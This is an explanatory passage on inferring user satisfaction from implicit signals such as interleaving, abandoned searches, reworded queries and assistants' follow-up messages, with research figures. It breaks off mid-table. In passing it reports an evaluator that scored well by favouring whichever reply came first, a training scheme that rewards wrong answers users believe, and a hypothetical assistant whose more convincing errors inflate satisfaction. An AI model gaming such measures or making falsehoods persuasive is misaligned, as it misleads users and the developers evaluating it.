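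*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of interleaving. Suppose the current ranking is a, b, c, d, e and the new one is b, c, a, f, g. A coin flip decides which ranking goes first, in this case the current one.

1. The current ranking contributes a and the new one contributes b.
2. The next unused item in both rankings is c, so it joins the list without credit to either.
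3. The current ranking contributes d. The new one contributes f, because a is already in the list.

The user sees a, b, c, d, f. Booking d counts as a win for the current ranking and booking f as a win for the new one. Each ranking goes first in about half of the searches, so position bias favours neither, and the company doesn't need to know how strong the bias is. Craswell and Radlinski describe the same principle at Bing, and add that users never see only the worse ranking.

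Zhang and colleagues compared interleaving with A/B tests for 29 changes to Airbnb's search. The two methods showed the same direction of effect 82% of the time, and the correlation between their estimated effects was 0.6. Interleaving needed about one-fiftieth as much traffic. In one test, the team deliberately moved a random listing to the top of the results. The A/B test took weeks to produce a conclusive result, while interleaving detected the harm with one day of data from a fraction of users. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a similar gain, with interleaving 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests over 10 experiments.

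Some of the disagreements between the two methods had a clear cause. One new ranking gave up a little booking probability to serve a second goal. In an A/B test, where users saw only the new ranking, bookings did not change. In the mixed list, its listings appeared next to more attractive ones from the current ranking, and it lost badly. The side-by-side comparison made users dissatisfied in a way they would not otherwise have been. Interleaving also works poorly for changes that affect the whole page, such as making the results more varied. Airbnb uses it to choose which changes to A/B test, then bases its final decision on the A/B test results.

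### Comparing two replies side by side

An assistant normally gives one reply, so the user has no alternatives to choose from. The examination model still applies to any links the reply cites, since users can open a source only if they read far enough to see it. Interleaving doesn't transfer directly, because alternating sentences from two replies would produce nonsense. The closest equivalent is to show users two whole replies and ask which is better. Developers and public websites collect many such votes, and they also use AI judges to compare replies. The order and length of the replies can affect both the users' votes and the AI judges' choices.

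Swapping the replies and asking again is an easy way to measure how order affects AI judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges chose whichever reply came first, in both orders, in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. The bias was strongest in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. It was much weaker in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where AI judges ranked sets of five answers and each position won between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected without bias.

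An unnoticed order effect can make a useless evaluator look excellent. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which had reported that a model could pick the reply people preferred with 95.2% accuracy. The test always put the preferred reply first, and the model had learned to favour the first reply. The correction splits each score into two parts. Suppose a positive score means that the first reply is better, and the model gives +2.5 with the preferred reply first and +0.5 with it second. Then:

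- Content part: (2.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.0
- Order part: (2.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.5

This model scores whichever reply comes first as better, although its score also partly reflects which reply people preferred. In the actual evaluator, the order part of the score was also about 1.5 times as large as the content part on average. Randomising the order would stop this from favouring one system overall, but many individual verdicts would still be wrong. Scoring both orders and subtracting one score from the other cancels the order effect and leaves only the content part.

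People seem less sensitive to the order of answers than AI models are. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people ranked four answers displayed in random order and slightly favoured those further to the right. AI models simulating users strongly favoured the earlier answers, so they are a poor way to measure this bias in real people.

Length had a clearer effect. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being ranked best by 1.15, which would double the odds over 500 characters if the effect compounds. The difference was smaller in other data. The preferred replies in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. The AI judges in the sortition paper chose the longer answer 53.7% of the time. The effect may depend on how much the replies differ in length and on what people asked for, so a correction measured on one service may not suit another.

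Arena, a website where people vote between replies from two unnamed models, corrects for style in its rankings. It estimates each model's strength from the votes, and adds terms for differences in length and formatting:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + w × (difference in style)

If a model wins mainly when its replies are longer, the analysis gives a larger weight *w* to length and a lower strength to the model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that also adjusts for loading time. These corrections treat length as a distraction, but a longer reply sometimes wins because it includes a step the user needed, and the votes alone cannot show how much of the length effect to remove.

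Some problems remain after such corrections. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing assistants, warns that some voters may not read both replies carefully. People in *PRISM-X* were also more likely to rank sycophantic answers best, and that preference is for the content of an answer, regardless of how it is displayed. As at Airbnb, a short reply that would have satisfied someone on its own may lose to a longer one shown beside it.

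### Users who never react

Most messages to an assistant get no rating, and the users who do rate them may not be typical. Inverse propensity weighting might correct for this. If a company knew how likely each user was to leave a rating, it could give more weight to ratings from users who rarely leave them.

In the earlier example, 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Out of 10,000 users, 80 leave a positive rating and 60 leave a negative one. A company that knew both response rates could count each positive rating as 100 users and each negative rating as 33.3, and recover the true figures of 8,000 and 2,000. But a company normally knows only the overall response rate, 140 out of 10,000. If it counts every rating as 71 users, the satisfied share stays at 57%, the same as in the raw ratings. If satisfied users were instead three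 times as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones, the same 140 ratings would mean that 31% of users were satisfied.

Position bias in search clicks is easier to measure than selection bias in ratings of an AI assistant. A search engine chooses each result's position before the user reacts to it, records that position, and can randomize it to measure its effect. But a user's decision to rate a reply depends partly on the experience that the rating is supposed to measure. A company can't randomize users' reasons for rating, even if it randomizes where the rating button appears.

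The reasons for thumbs-downs matter because they imply different weights. Suppose that 5% of users annoyed by a slow reply give it a thumbs-down, but only 0.5% of those who receive a factual error do, because most don't notice it. Fifty thumbs-downs for slowness then represent 1,000 users, while fifty for errors represent 10,000. If the log records a hundred thumbs-downs without the reasons, the company can't tell how to weight each one and could easily conclude that speed is as big a problem as accuracy. Users who never notice an error have no chance of reporting it, so weighting can't recover their experience, just as it can't recover clicks on a search position that nobody sees.

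Asking a random sample of users for feedback helps because the company then knows how likely each person was to be asked, though it still doesn't know how likely they were to answer. Chuklin and de Rijke recruited 12 volunteers to share their searches, and showed a short questionnaire after at most half of those searches. The volunteers could mute it for an hour or a day. Of the 2,334 searches they shared, 243 came with a satisfaction rating.

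## Searches that end without a click

Search researchers used to treat abandonment as a sign of dissatisfaction, and some worked on ways to reduce it. By the late 2000s, though, search engines were putting weather forecasts, share prices and phone numbers on the results page, so someone who only wanted a phone number no longer had any reason to click.

### How many abandoned searches could have succeeded

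Li and colleagues sampled abandoned queries from one week of Google's logs in autumn 2008 to estimate how common good abandonment was under their 24-hour definition. They drew 400 queries from phones and 400 from computers for each of the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each type for China.

They first judged, without looking at the results, whether an ideal results page could have met the need behind each query. A search for the weather in New York qualified, but a search for free ringtones did not, because the user presumably wanted to download something. The table shows the share of queries that qualified, including those marked "maybe".

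| Country | Abandoned queries from phones | Abandoned queries from computers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

Li and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds, since real results pages are not ideal. They judged that Google's actual pages had clearly or possibly answered 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries. Phone users seemed to have simpler needs. In the United States, 43% of the answerable phone queries were for a local address or phone number. Web pages were also slow and awkward to open on the phones of the time, so people had a reason to search for things the results page could show.

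The main weakness is that the researchers guessed from the query alone what people wanted. One of them later noticed how easily this could go wrong when he searched on his phone for "iupui", the name of a team in a basketball game he was watching. The researchers would have classified this as a search for the university's website, which a results page cannot satisfy. But he only wanted to know what the letters stood for, and he stopped once he had read the name. The upper bounds could therefore be too low. The opposite mistake is just as easy to imagine, such as when a person leaves a weather forecast because it is for the wrong town.

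Counts of abandoned queries also leave out people who have stopped trying. Local searches were the largest group of answerable queries from computers in China, but made up less than 3% of those from phones. Google often handled these searches badly, and Li and colleagues suggest that phone users may have given up on them sooner. If so, a low abandonment rate for one type of search could mean either that those searches work well or that people have stopped making them.

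### Asking people why they left

The researchers behind *Leaving So Soon?* asked the searchers themselves. They gave 186 people at Microsoft a browser add-on that asked for a reason whenever they abandoned a query. Abualsaud (2021), in *Users, Queries, and Bad Abandonment in Web Search*, reports the breakdown:

- 41% of abandonments came from dissatisfaction with the results.
- 31% came from satisfaction, for example because the answer was on the page.
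- 13% happened because the person thought of a better query before looking at the results.
- 3% happened because the search wasn't important enough to continue.
- 1% came from an interruption, such as a lost connection.
- 10% had some other reason.

The people who thought of a better query presumably went on to use it, so this study counted some searches that Li and colleagues would have excluded. Its 31% is therefore not a direct check on their estimates. The figure for interruptions is probably too low, because someone whose connection drops or whose bus arrives is unlikely to answer a pop-up question. Interruptions may also be more common outside the one company where the participants worked. *What's interrupting your search?*, a study of mobile searching, cites research in which people put off searches because they were travelling or had no internet connection.

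Even in a bad abandonment, the page may have contained the answer. Abualsaud had people look up simple facts, such as the length of the Las Vegas monorail, and controlled the results they saw. Some pages had one correct result, placed anywhere from first to tenth, and others had none. People were more likely to search again without clicking when the results were worse, and they decided quickly. In a follow-up with an eye tracker, people who saw the correct result usually clicked it. Most of those who abandoned the page hadn't looked far enough to see it.

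### An answer box that raises abandonment

Suppose a search engine adds a box at the top of the page that answers simple questions, and the company somehow knows which abandonments were good. The numbers here are invented.

| Per 100 searches | Without the box | With the box |
|---|---|---|
| All abandonments | 30 | 40 |
| Good abandonments | 6 | 20 |
| Bad abandonments | 24 | 20 |

With the box, four fewer people per 100 searches leave without what they wanted. But abandonment rises by a third, so a team that treats every abandonment as a failure would remove the box. Treating every abandonment as a success would favour the box, but it would also favour a broken page that made ten more people give up. The team needs to know how many of the 40 abandonments were bad, which it can't learn from a log of queries and clicks.

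### Recognising good abandonment from behaviour

Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, used what was visible on a phone's screen, and for how long, to separate good abandonments from bad ones. They gave 60 people five small tasks, such as converting a measurement or finding a recent sports score, and asked them after each one how satisfied they were. Satisfaction came from an answer box in 56% of cases, a website in 25%, the extract under a link in 11% and an image in 7%.

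A phone cannot record what its owner reads, so the researchers estimated it. They multiplied the time an answer was on the screen by the share of the screen it filled:

Estimated reading time = Σ (seconds on screen × share of the screen filled)

If an answer fills half the screen for 10 seconds, and then a quarter of the screen for 4 seconds after the user scrolls, its estimated reading time is 5 + 1 = 6 seconds.

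Satisfied users spent more time on answers relative to the answers' size. Dissatisfied users swiped further and had more of the ordinary results in view, probably because they were still looking. Total time on the results page was not significantly related to satisfaction. Each signal was weak, so the researchers combined them in a classifier, a program that learned from labelled examples to sort abandoned queries into good and bad. They tested it on 461 abandoned queries from the phone study and 3,489 from a digital assistant's logs, which crowd workers had labelled from screenshots.

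| Method | Accuracy in the phone study | Accuracy on the assistant's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that every abandonment is bad | 68% | 55% |
| Assume that it is good unless the user rewords the query | 61% | 53% |
| Classifier using the query and session | 73% | 64% |
| Classifier using gestures and what was on screen | 70% | 64% |
| Classifier using all of these | 75% | 68% |

Counting every abandoned search as good was the worst method on both sets of queries. Fewer than half of the queries it counted as good were satisfactory. The full classifier was the best method, but in the phone study it was only seven percentage points better than counting every abandoned search as bad.

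The labels were also uncertain. People in the phone study rated whole tasks, so the researchers labelled the last query of a satisfying task as good and every earlier one as bad. This assumes that searching again means the previous query failed, which may make rewording look more informative than it is. For the assistant's logs, the first two crowd workers to judge a query agreed only 73% of the time.

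Errors of this size matter in the answer-box example. In the phone study, the full classifier recognised 78% of good abandonments and 74% of bad ones. If it did the same here, the number it labelled as bad per 100 searches would be:

- Without the box: 0.74 × 24 + 0.22 × 6 = 19.1
- With the box: 0.74 × 20 + 0.22 × 20 = 19.2

With the classifier, the box no longer appears to do harm, but none of the improvement shows up either. The box creates 14 more good abandonments, and the classifier misclassifies about three of them as bad, which cancels out the fall in real failures. A company that knew the error rates could correct for them and recover the true figures of 24 and 20. The correction works only if the error rates are the same with and without the box, but a new kind of answer could easily change how people scroll and read.

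Giving the classifier data on which kinds of answer were on the page raised its accuracy to 78% in the phone study and 70% on the logs. Williams and colleagues left this information out because the search engine controls it. If a weather box counts as a sign of satisfaction, a system optimized to raise predicted satisfaction may learn to show weather boxes to everyone. User gestures are harder, though not impossible, for the search engine to influence.

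Microsoft's Bing made a similar change. According to Machmouchi, in *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction*, Bing first counted an abandoned search as a success if the page contained certain elements, so even a box with the wrong answer would count. It later adopted a method based on the user's behaviour across the whole session. *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014) also supports looking beyond the single query. It reports that using the surrounding searches made predictions of why people left 22% more accurate than the best earlier classifier.

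Most of this work used labelled examples collected in advance, but Khabsa and colleagues added a model of what was on users' screens to a live measure of search success and tried it in an A/B test with millions of users. Accounting for good abandonment significantly changed how the measure performed. Search companies could therefore use such a correction when deciding which version of a search engine to ship, where the mistakes in the answer-box example would do harm.

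### How AI summaries change clicking

AI-written summaries can answer many more questions than a weather box, so they make clicks rarer. In the browsing data from March 2025, sessions ended more often after pages with a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later and closer analysis of that data by Pew's researchers, found that about 18% of searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

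Longer queries and questions were more likely to produce an overview, and people may click less after such queries anyway, so the researchers controlled for the query's length and form and for each person's habits. Overviews were still associated with fewer clicks and more ended sessions. The association with ended sessions was much weaker for queries that began with a question word, which tended to end the session even without an overview.

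The researchers may have put some visits in the wrong group because they did not have the pages people saw. They instead ran the searches again in April and recorded which ones produced an overview then.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment avoids most of these problems because it hid overviews from people at random. According to ProMarket, an overview reduced clicks to outside websites by 39.8%. PPC Land reported that clicks on advertisements did not change, perhaps because a person who wants to buy something still has to visit a shop. Overviews clearly cause people to click less, but click rates cannot show whether a particular person who didn't click had a good answer.

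### Predicting satisfaction with an AI overview

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues presented STaRS, a system designed to answer that question for individual searches. It uses the overview's text and the user's behaviour to predict the rating from 1 to 5 that the user would give the overview.

Older rules for interpreting behaviour work poorly here, because they were designed to judge the results below the overview. Suppose someone searches for visa requirements and gets an overview that leaves out the fee, so they spend three minutes on the embassy's website. The 30-second rule counts that visit as a success, but the person made it only because the overview had failed.

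The researchers used two datasets. In the first, 31 people worked on search tasks in a laboratory and rated the overview after each of 554 queries. The second was the 6,589 rated searches from a commercial search engine, where a card under the overview also asked people why they gave their rating. In both, the researchers recorded how long the overview and the ordinary results were on screen, which results people opened and for how long, and what they searched for next.

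STaRS uses a language model to interpret these records in three steps:

1. The model reads the query, the overview, a description of each behaviour, and the text of any result the user viewed or opened.
2. It writes down what each behaviour suggests about the overview, and marks it as positive, negative or neutral.
3. It combines these interpretations into a predicted rating.

The researchers trained a small model to do this on the commercial data. To create reference interpretations for scoring its output, they first had a larger model interpret each training search five times and kept the attempts that predicted the right rating. They then kept the marks that appeared in most of those attempts, and discarded any behaviour whose removal barely changed the predicted rating. They rewarded the small model for predicting the user's rating accurately and for matching the remaining marks, which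 no human had checked for accuracy.

The table shows how well several methods predicted people's ratings. The commercial figures come from 1,318 searches that the researchers kept out of training. The laboratory dataset was too small for training, so for that dataset STaRS used the larger model with the same three steps.

| Method | Correlation with ratings, commercial searches | Correlation with ratings, laboratory |
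|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule using clicks and reworded queries | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Fixed rule using dwell time | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Best AI judge that saw only the text | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Best conventional model using behaviour and a quality score | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| STaRS | 0.46 | 0.41 |

On the commercial searches, an AI judge that ignored the user's behaviour did better than either of the fixed rules. Behaviour still helps, but the gap between the judge's 0.37 and STaRS's 0.46 exaggerates how much, because STaRS had trained on thousands of this search engine's ratings and the judge had not. A fairer comparison uses the same untrained model with and without behaviour. Adding behaviour raised its correlation from 0.35 to 0.41 on the commercial searches and from 0.29 to 0.41 in the laboratory. When the researchers kept the behaviour but removed the text of the overview, the laboratory figure fell to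 0.17. Behaviour seems to help mainly when the model also has the text the user was reacting to.

In one search, for example, a user looked for "Conference poster layout", had the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". A version of the system trained without the marks attributed the long viewing time to a thorough overview, and the new search to the overview having missed what the user wanted. The user said the overview was too wordy, but did not tick "Not What I Wanted". The full system identified the wordiness and attributed the new search to the user having adopted the suggested layout. Across the test searches, the full system's interpretations included at least one of the user's stated reasons half the time, compared with 40% for the version without the marks.

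STaRS is still a poor guide to any one search, since its predictions on the commercial data were off by an average of 1.08 points on a five-point scale. All the ratings also came from people who stayed long enough to fill in the card, so the data exclude those who left at once, satisfied or frustrated, whose lack of response is the hardest to interpret.

### When a conversation stops

Nearly every conversation with an assistant ends with a reply that the user doesn't answer. The log looks the same whether the reply met the user's need or the user gave up, was called away, or believed a false answer and acted on it.

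It is also harder to tell when a conversation has ended than when a search has. A 24-hour wait is long enough for someone who wants an exchange rate, but someone who asks an assistant for a bread recipe may not know for three days whether it worked, and can then return to the same conversation to complain. Under a 30-minute inactivity limit, the recipe counts as a finished conversation and the complaint as a new session.

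Different evidence would help to identify each case:

| Why the user stopped | What could show it |
|---|---|
| The reply met the need | The user says so, and a check confirms the reply or its result, such as code that runs |
| The user gave up | The user says so, or asks the same thing somewhere else |
| Something interrupted the user | The user later returns and carries on from the same point |
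| The user believed a false answer | Someone checks the reply, or the consequences come to light |

A company can see whether a user comes back, but usually not whether that user asked a rival assistant or a colleague. Studies in which volunteers share their browsing, as in Pew's panel, could follow people from one service to another. For most other cases, the simplest method is to ask a random sample of people soon after they stop, as the Microsoft add-on did. However, people who were interrupted or annoyed may not reply.

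A survey cannot reveal false answers that users believed. Suppose 100 users end their conversations with an assistant: 60 got what they needed, 20 gave up, 10 were interrupted and 10 believed a false answer. A new version of the assistant makes its errors sound more convincing, so eight of the users who would have given up now believe a false answer instead. If everyone who wasn't interrupted answers a survey honestly, the number who say they were satisfied rises from 70 to 78, although the number who got what they needed is still 60.

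Chapekis and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which AI Overviews appeared for 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy, gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. A parent who reads one of these overviews and closes the browser without clicking a result may have received good or bad advice. Checking that advice later would require a copy of exactly what the search engine showed.

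## Rewording the question as a sign of failure

A user who rewords a search leaves a second query to compare with the first, which gives us much more to interpret than when a user stops searching. In 2012, a day after a fatal accident in Greenfield, Minnesota, someone searched for "greenfield, mn accident", clicked on a result and spent 36 seconds there, which the 30-second rule counts as a success. But the page described an accident from 2010, and the right page was not in the top 20 results. The person then searched for "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota" and clicked on a different page.

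*Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) uses this search to show how the next query can reveal that a click was misleading. The second query was a reformulation, a new attempt to meet the same need. Developers of assistants also look for reformulations in users' next messages, and some train models on what they find.

### Detecting a reworded query

A log doesn't record whether two queries express the same need, so researchers infer it from how similar the queries are, how much time passed between them and what the user changed.

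Hassan and colleagues began with a rule simple enough to apply to an entire log. They counted a search as unsatisfactory if a similar query followed within five minutes. They considered two queries similar if they shared at least one word, ignoring capitalization and common words such as "the".

Researchers examined a week of searches by many users. The log contained no ratings, so they used clicks that lasted at least 30 seconds as a rough check. The table shows how often the first query in a pair got such a click, relative to the average for all pairs.

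| When the next query came | It shared a word with the first | It shared no word |
|---|---|---|
| Within five minutes | 30% below average | 20% above average |
| Later | 40% above average | 1% below average |

A query that repeats a word from the previous one is a bad sign if it comes quickly and a good sign if it comes later. Someone who searches for "christmas crafts for kids", reads for a while and then searches for "easy snowman christmas crafts" has probably found something worth pursuing.

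The rule fails for someone who looks up the heights of one celebrity after another. The queries share words and follow each other quickly, and the person doesn't click if the answers appear on the results page, so the rule counts these successful searches as failures.

The type of edit can help show whether the first search failed. Replacing one celebrity's name with another suggests a new need, whereas changing "la map" to "louisiana map" suggests that the search engine returned maps of Los Angeles. Earlier researchers sorted edits by form (adding, removing or reordering words) or by purpose (making the query narrower or broader), using hand-written rules or small samples. Some edits remain ambiguous. A person who changes "chiropractor" to "chiropractor pittsburgh" may be repairing a vague query, or may have read what a chiropractor does and decided to see one.

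Hassan and colleagues then built models with richer measures of similarity and time, and tested them on searches explicitly labeled for success. A model that used only queries predicted satisfaction more accurately than models based on clicks, and a model that used both queries and clicks was the most accurate.

People may also reword a query because its results have gone out of date. Kiseleva, Crestan and colleagues (2014) give the example of "CIKM conference", a search for an annual computer science meeting. In 2013 the page for that year's meeting satisfied people, but by 2014 it was out of date. A sudden rise in rewording for one query can reveal stale results, even if the ranking hasn't changed.

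### Struggling or exploring

Longer sessions are harder to interpret. Someone who enters ten queries about kitchen floors may be happily comparing materials, or may be unable to find out whether cork survives a leaking dishwasher. Hassan, White and colleagues point out in *Struggling or Exploring?* (2014) that both kinds of searcher issue many queries and visit many results.

*Feature Modulation to Improve Struggle Detection in Web Search* (2021) describes how researchers usually distinguish struggling from exploring. Annotators read recorded sessions and label those in which the searcher seems to be struggling, and a classifier learns to predict the labels from logged behaviour. The 2014 classifier used measures of the searcher's effort, and the researchers allowed for sessions that involved both exploring and struggling. In 60% of long sessions, people's actions suggested that they were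 struggling. As with relevance labels, though, the annotators had to guess what someone else was trying to do.

Odijk, White and colleagues (2015) note in *Struggling and Success in Web Search* that struggling with a search leaves people frustrated even if they eventually find what they wanted. Smith and Kantor's participants stayed successful with a degraded search engine by doing extra work, which a measure of reformulation might have revealed.

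A reworded query does not necessarily mean that the whole task failed. Hassan and colleagues found that in successful tasks with several queries, success tended to build up gradually. The early queries may have taught people what to ask for.

### What a follow-up message can mean

With an assistant, people expect to write more than one message, so a second message on the same subject is weaker evidence of failure than a second query. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and gets one. The next message could mean several things:

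| Next message | What it does | Does it suggest that the reply failed? |
|---|---|---|
| "I said no mushrooms" | Corrects the reply | Yes, if the user did say so |
| "What does al dente mean?" | Asks for clarification | Perhaps, or the user may just be curious |
| "Could you make it vegan?" | Adds a requirement | Not by the standard of the first message |
| "What wine goes with it?" | Extends the task | No, and it may suggest success |
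| "How do I renew my passport?" | Changes the subject | Unclear |

Shared words don't help much in telling these apart, because a correction like "No, the other one" may share no words with the original request. Researchers therefore ask a language model to read the conversation and classify each message.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. They marked every later user message that gave feedback on a reply, whether praise, a rephrased request, a complaint with or without a correction, or a request for missing information. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given the same task, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Newer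 models would probably do better, but the researchers didn't always agree with each other either, especially on the exact type of feedback.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to ordinary ChatGPT use. An AI classifier graded interactions by reading the user's next message for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) reports that such grades agreed only marginally with users' own ratings. The OpenAI study attributed this to the difficulty of inferring satisfaction from text alone. The method also can't grade the last reply in a conversation, because no user message follows it.

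Gooding and Grefenstette, of Google DeepMind, tried using the shape of the conversation instead. They had about 2,100 conversations that the participants had rated. They converted each message into a point in space, with messages of similar meaning close together, and measured the path from point to point. Their measures included how far the conversation drifted from the user's stated goal and how much the assistant repeated itself.

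Their results resemble the distinction between struggling and exploring. People were less satisfied when a troubleshooting conversation drifted, but long and indirect brainstorming conversations could be satisfying as long as the user's own ideas stayed consistent. When shown pairs of conversations with different ratings, a model that used only the path and timing picked the better-rated one 68% of the time. An AI judge that read the full text was right 70% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 80%. The path and timing of a conversation therefore seem to carry information about satisfaction that the judge doesn't capture.

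### How often a repeated question marks a failure

Even a perfect detector of similar follow-ups would be mediocre at identifying failed answers. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 20% of them fail. Users send a similar follow-up after half of the failed answers and 10% of the good ones. The detector would flag 180 answers, of which 100 had failed, and miss the other 100 failures.

| | Similar follow-up | No similar follow-up | Total |
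|---|---|---|---|
| Failed answers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Good answers | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 similar follow-ups, 100 (56%) come after a failed answer. Of the 820 answers without a similar follow-up, 100 (12%) also failed. A developer who treats every similar follow-up as a sign of failure will wrongly penalise 80 good answers and miss half of the bad ones.

The general formula is:

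Share of re-asks that mark a failure = f × r / (f × r + (1 − f) × g)

Here *f* is the share of answers that fail, *r* is the share of failures that users re-ask, and *g* is the share of good answers that draw a similar follow-up. If the assistant improves until only 5% of its answers fail, and *r* and *g* stay the same, users re-ask after 25 failures and 95 good answers. Only 21% of re-asks then mark a failure, so re-asking becomes a less reliable sign of failure as the assistant gets better.

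The rates also depend heavily on what went wrong. *IEvoAgent* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to label 214,111 turns from LMSYS and WildChat with the type of error in each reply, if any, and the user's reaction. The ranges in the table cover the two collections.

| Assistant's reply | User rephrases or repeats the request | User supplies a correction | User carries on or drops the matter |
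|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 5% | 1% | 81% |
| Ignores the question | 33–38% | 6–11% | 29–34% |
| States something false | 9% | 14–20% | 52–57% |

Users usually notice when a reply ignores their question, but they rephrase their request after a false statement almost as rarely as after a good reply. Suppose again that 20% of answers fail. If all the failures are ignored questions, and users rephrase after 33% of them and after 5% of good answers, then 62% of rephrased requests follow a failure. If all the failures are false statements, the figure is 31%, not much better than the 20% expected from picking answers at random. Corrections are a better sign of a false statement, but only users who know the truth can make them.

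The same AI model labeled both the replies and the users' reactions, so a user's complaint may have influenced how the model labeled the reply. If so, the connection between errors and complaints is weaker than it appears in the table.

### Training on what users write next

If a re-ask suggests that an answer was wrong, a developer can use it to train a model without paying anyone to grade answers. Kaiser (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Feedback for Conversational Question Answering*, describes a system called CONQUER that does this for factual questions. It learns in three steps:

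1. The system answers a question.
2. A classifier estimates how likely it is that the user's next question rewords the last one.
3. The more likely a rewording is, the lower the reward for the answer.

To train and test the system, Kaiser also built ConvRef, a collection of conversations that includes users' reformulations. Factual questions suit this method because the user usually either asks the same thing again or moves on. After "Who played Claire in the TV show Outlander?", the question "What about Jamie?" expresses a new need, even though it makes no sense without the first question. But a user who is given the wrong actor's name and believes it will also move on, so CONQUER rewards the mistake.

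Assistants that write longer replies need a different approach, because the next message rarely sorts into just two kinds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, use only the complaints. In a dataset of 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT, an AI model had found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. DRIFT treats each reply that drew a complaint as a bad example. For the good example, the model in training writes a new reply after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. Training then makes the new reply more likely relative to the old one, by minimising:

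loss = −log σ(β × (change for the new reply − change for the old reply))

The change for a reply is the logarithm of the trained model's probability of writing it divided by a frozen reference model's probability of writing it. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The method assumes that a new reply written with the complaint in view will usually be better, but the formula includes no check that it is.

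DRIFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. On AlpacaEval2, which compares a model's replies with a reference model's, its win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. After a correction for length, the rise was only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so much of the improvement seems to have come from longer replies. A rival method, SPIN, used replies that had satisfied users as its good examples and lowered the WildBench score to 37.9. Complaints were more useful than praise in this comparison, partly because the praised replies were a fixed set and the model could become better than them.

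Praise is also an imperfect sign that the assistant did well. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the assistant for complying with requests it should have refused.

Cai and colleagues used their labelled turns to build a system called IEvoAgent. It first trains a model on replies that GPT-4o rewrote to address users' feedback. During a conversation, it then predicts how the user would react to each draft reply. If it predicts a poor reaction, it rewrites its own instructions and tries again. The version based on Alibaba's Qwen model scored 46.5 on WildBench, compared with 43.4 for the original model.

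Users' reactions may not explain that gain, since a version without them scored 46.3. They did help on a test of responding to corrections, where the score was 58.8 with them and 55.6 without. Twenty-four people who tried both versions were more satisfied overall with the one that used reactions, rating it 3.96 out of 5 and the other 3.54. But they rated its individual replies slightly lower, at 3.42 compared with 3.47.

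### What a complaint adds

A complaint often says what was wrong with the reply. Liu and colleagues tested whether this information helps. They took conversations in which users had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write two new replies to the original message, one from scratch and one after reading the old reply and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replies of one kind or the other. The table shows the results with conversations from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer, more complex ones.

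| Training replies | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| From scratch, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, conversations with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of replies, those written using the complaint gave the best results on short questions and the worst on long ones. With LMSYS conversations, they again gave the worst results on long questions. On short questions, they helped Vicuna slightly and made no difference to Mistral.

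Liu and colleagues suggest that the short questions leave more unsaid, while WildBench requests are already clear. The training examples paired each new reply with the user's first message, so if someone asked for a chart and later wanted labels on one axis, the model learned to add the labels before anyone requested them. That can be a good guess when a request is vague, but when a request is detailed, the model should follow the instructions.

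Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such studies underestimate feedback because their evaluators fail to notice the improvement. To test this on replies with known faults, they took strong replies to 500 hard questions and had an AI model add one subtle error of each of four kinds. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts became one that deletes them all. Other models then revised the faulty replies, with or without a message explaining how to fix the error. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 complaints from real conversations, keeping only those that would apply to anyone asking the same question. About half met that condition.

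| Revising model and data | Problems fixed without feedback | Problems fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
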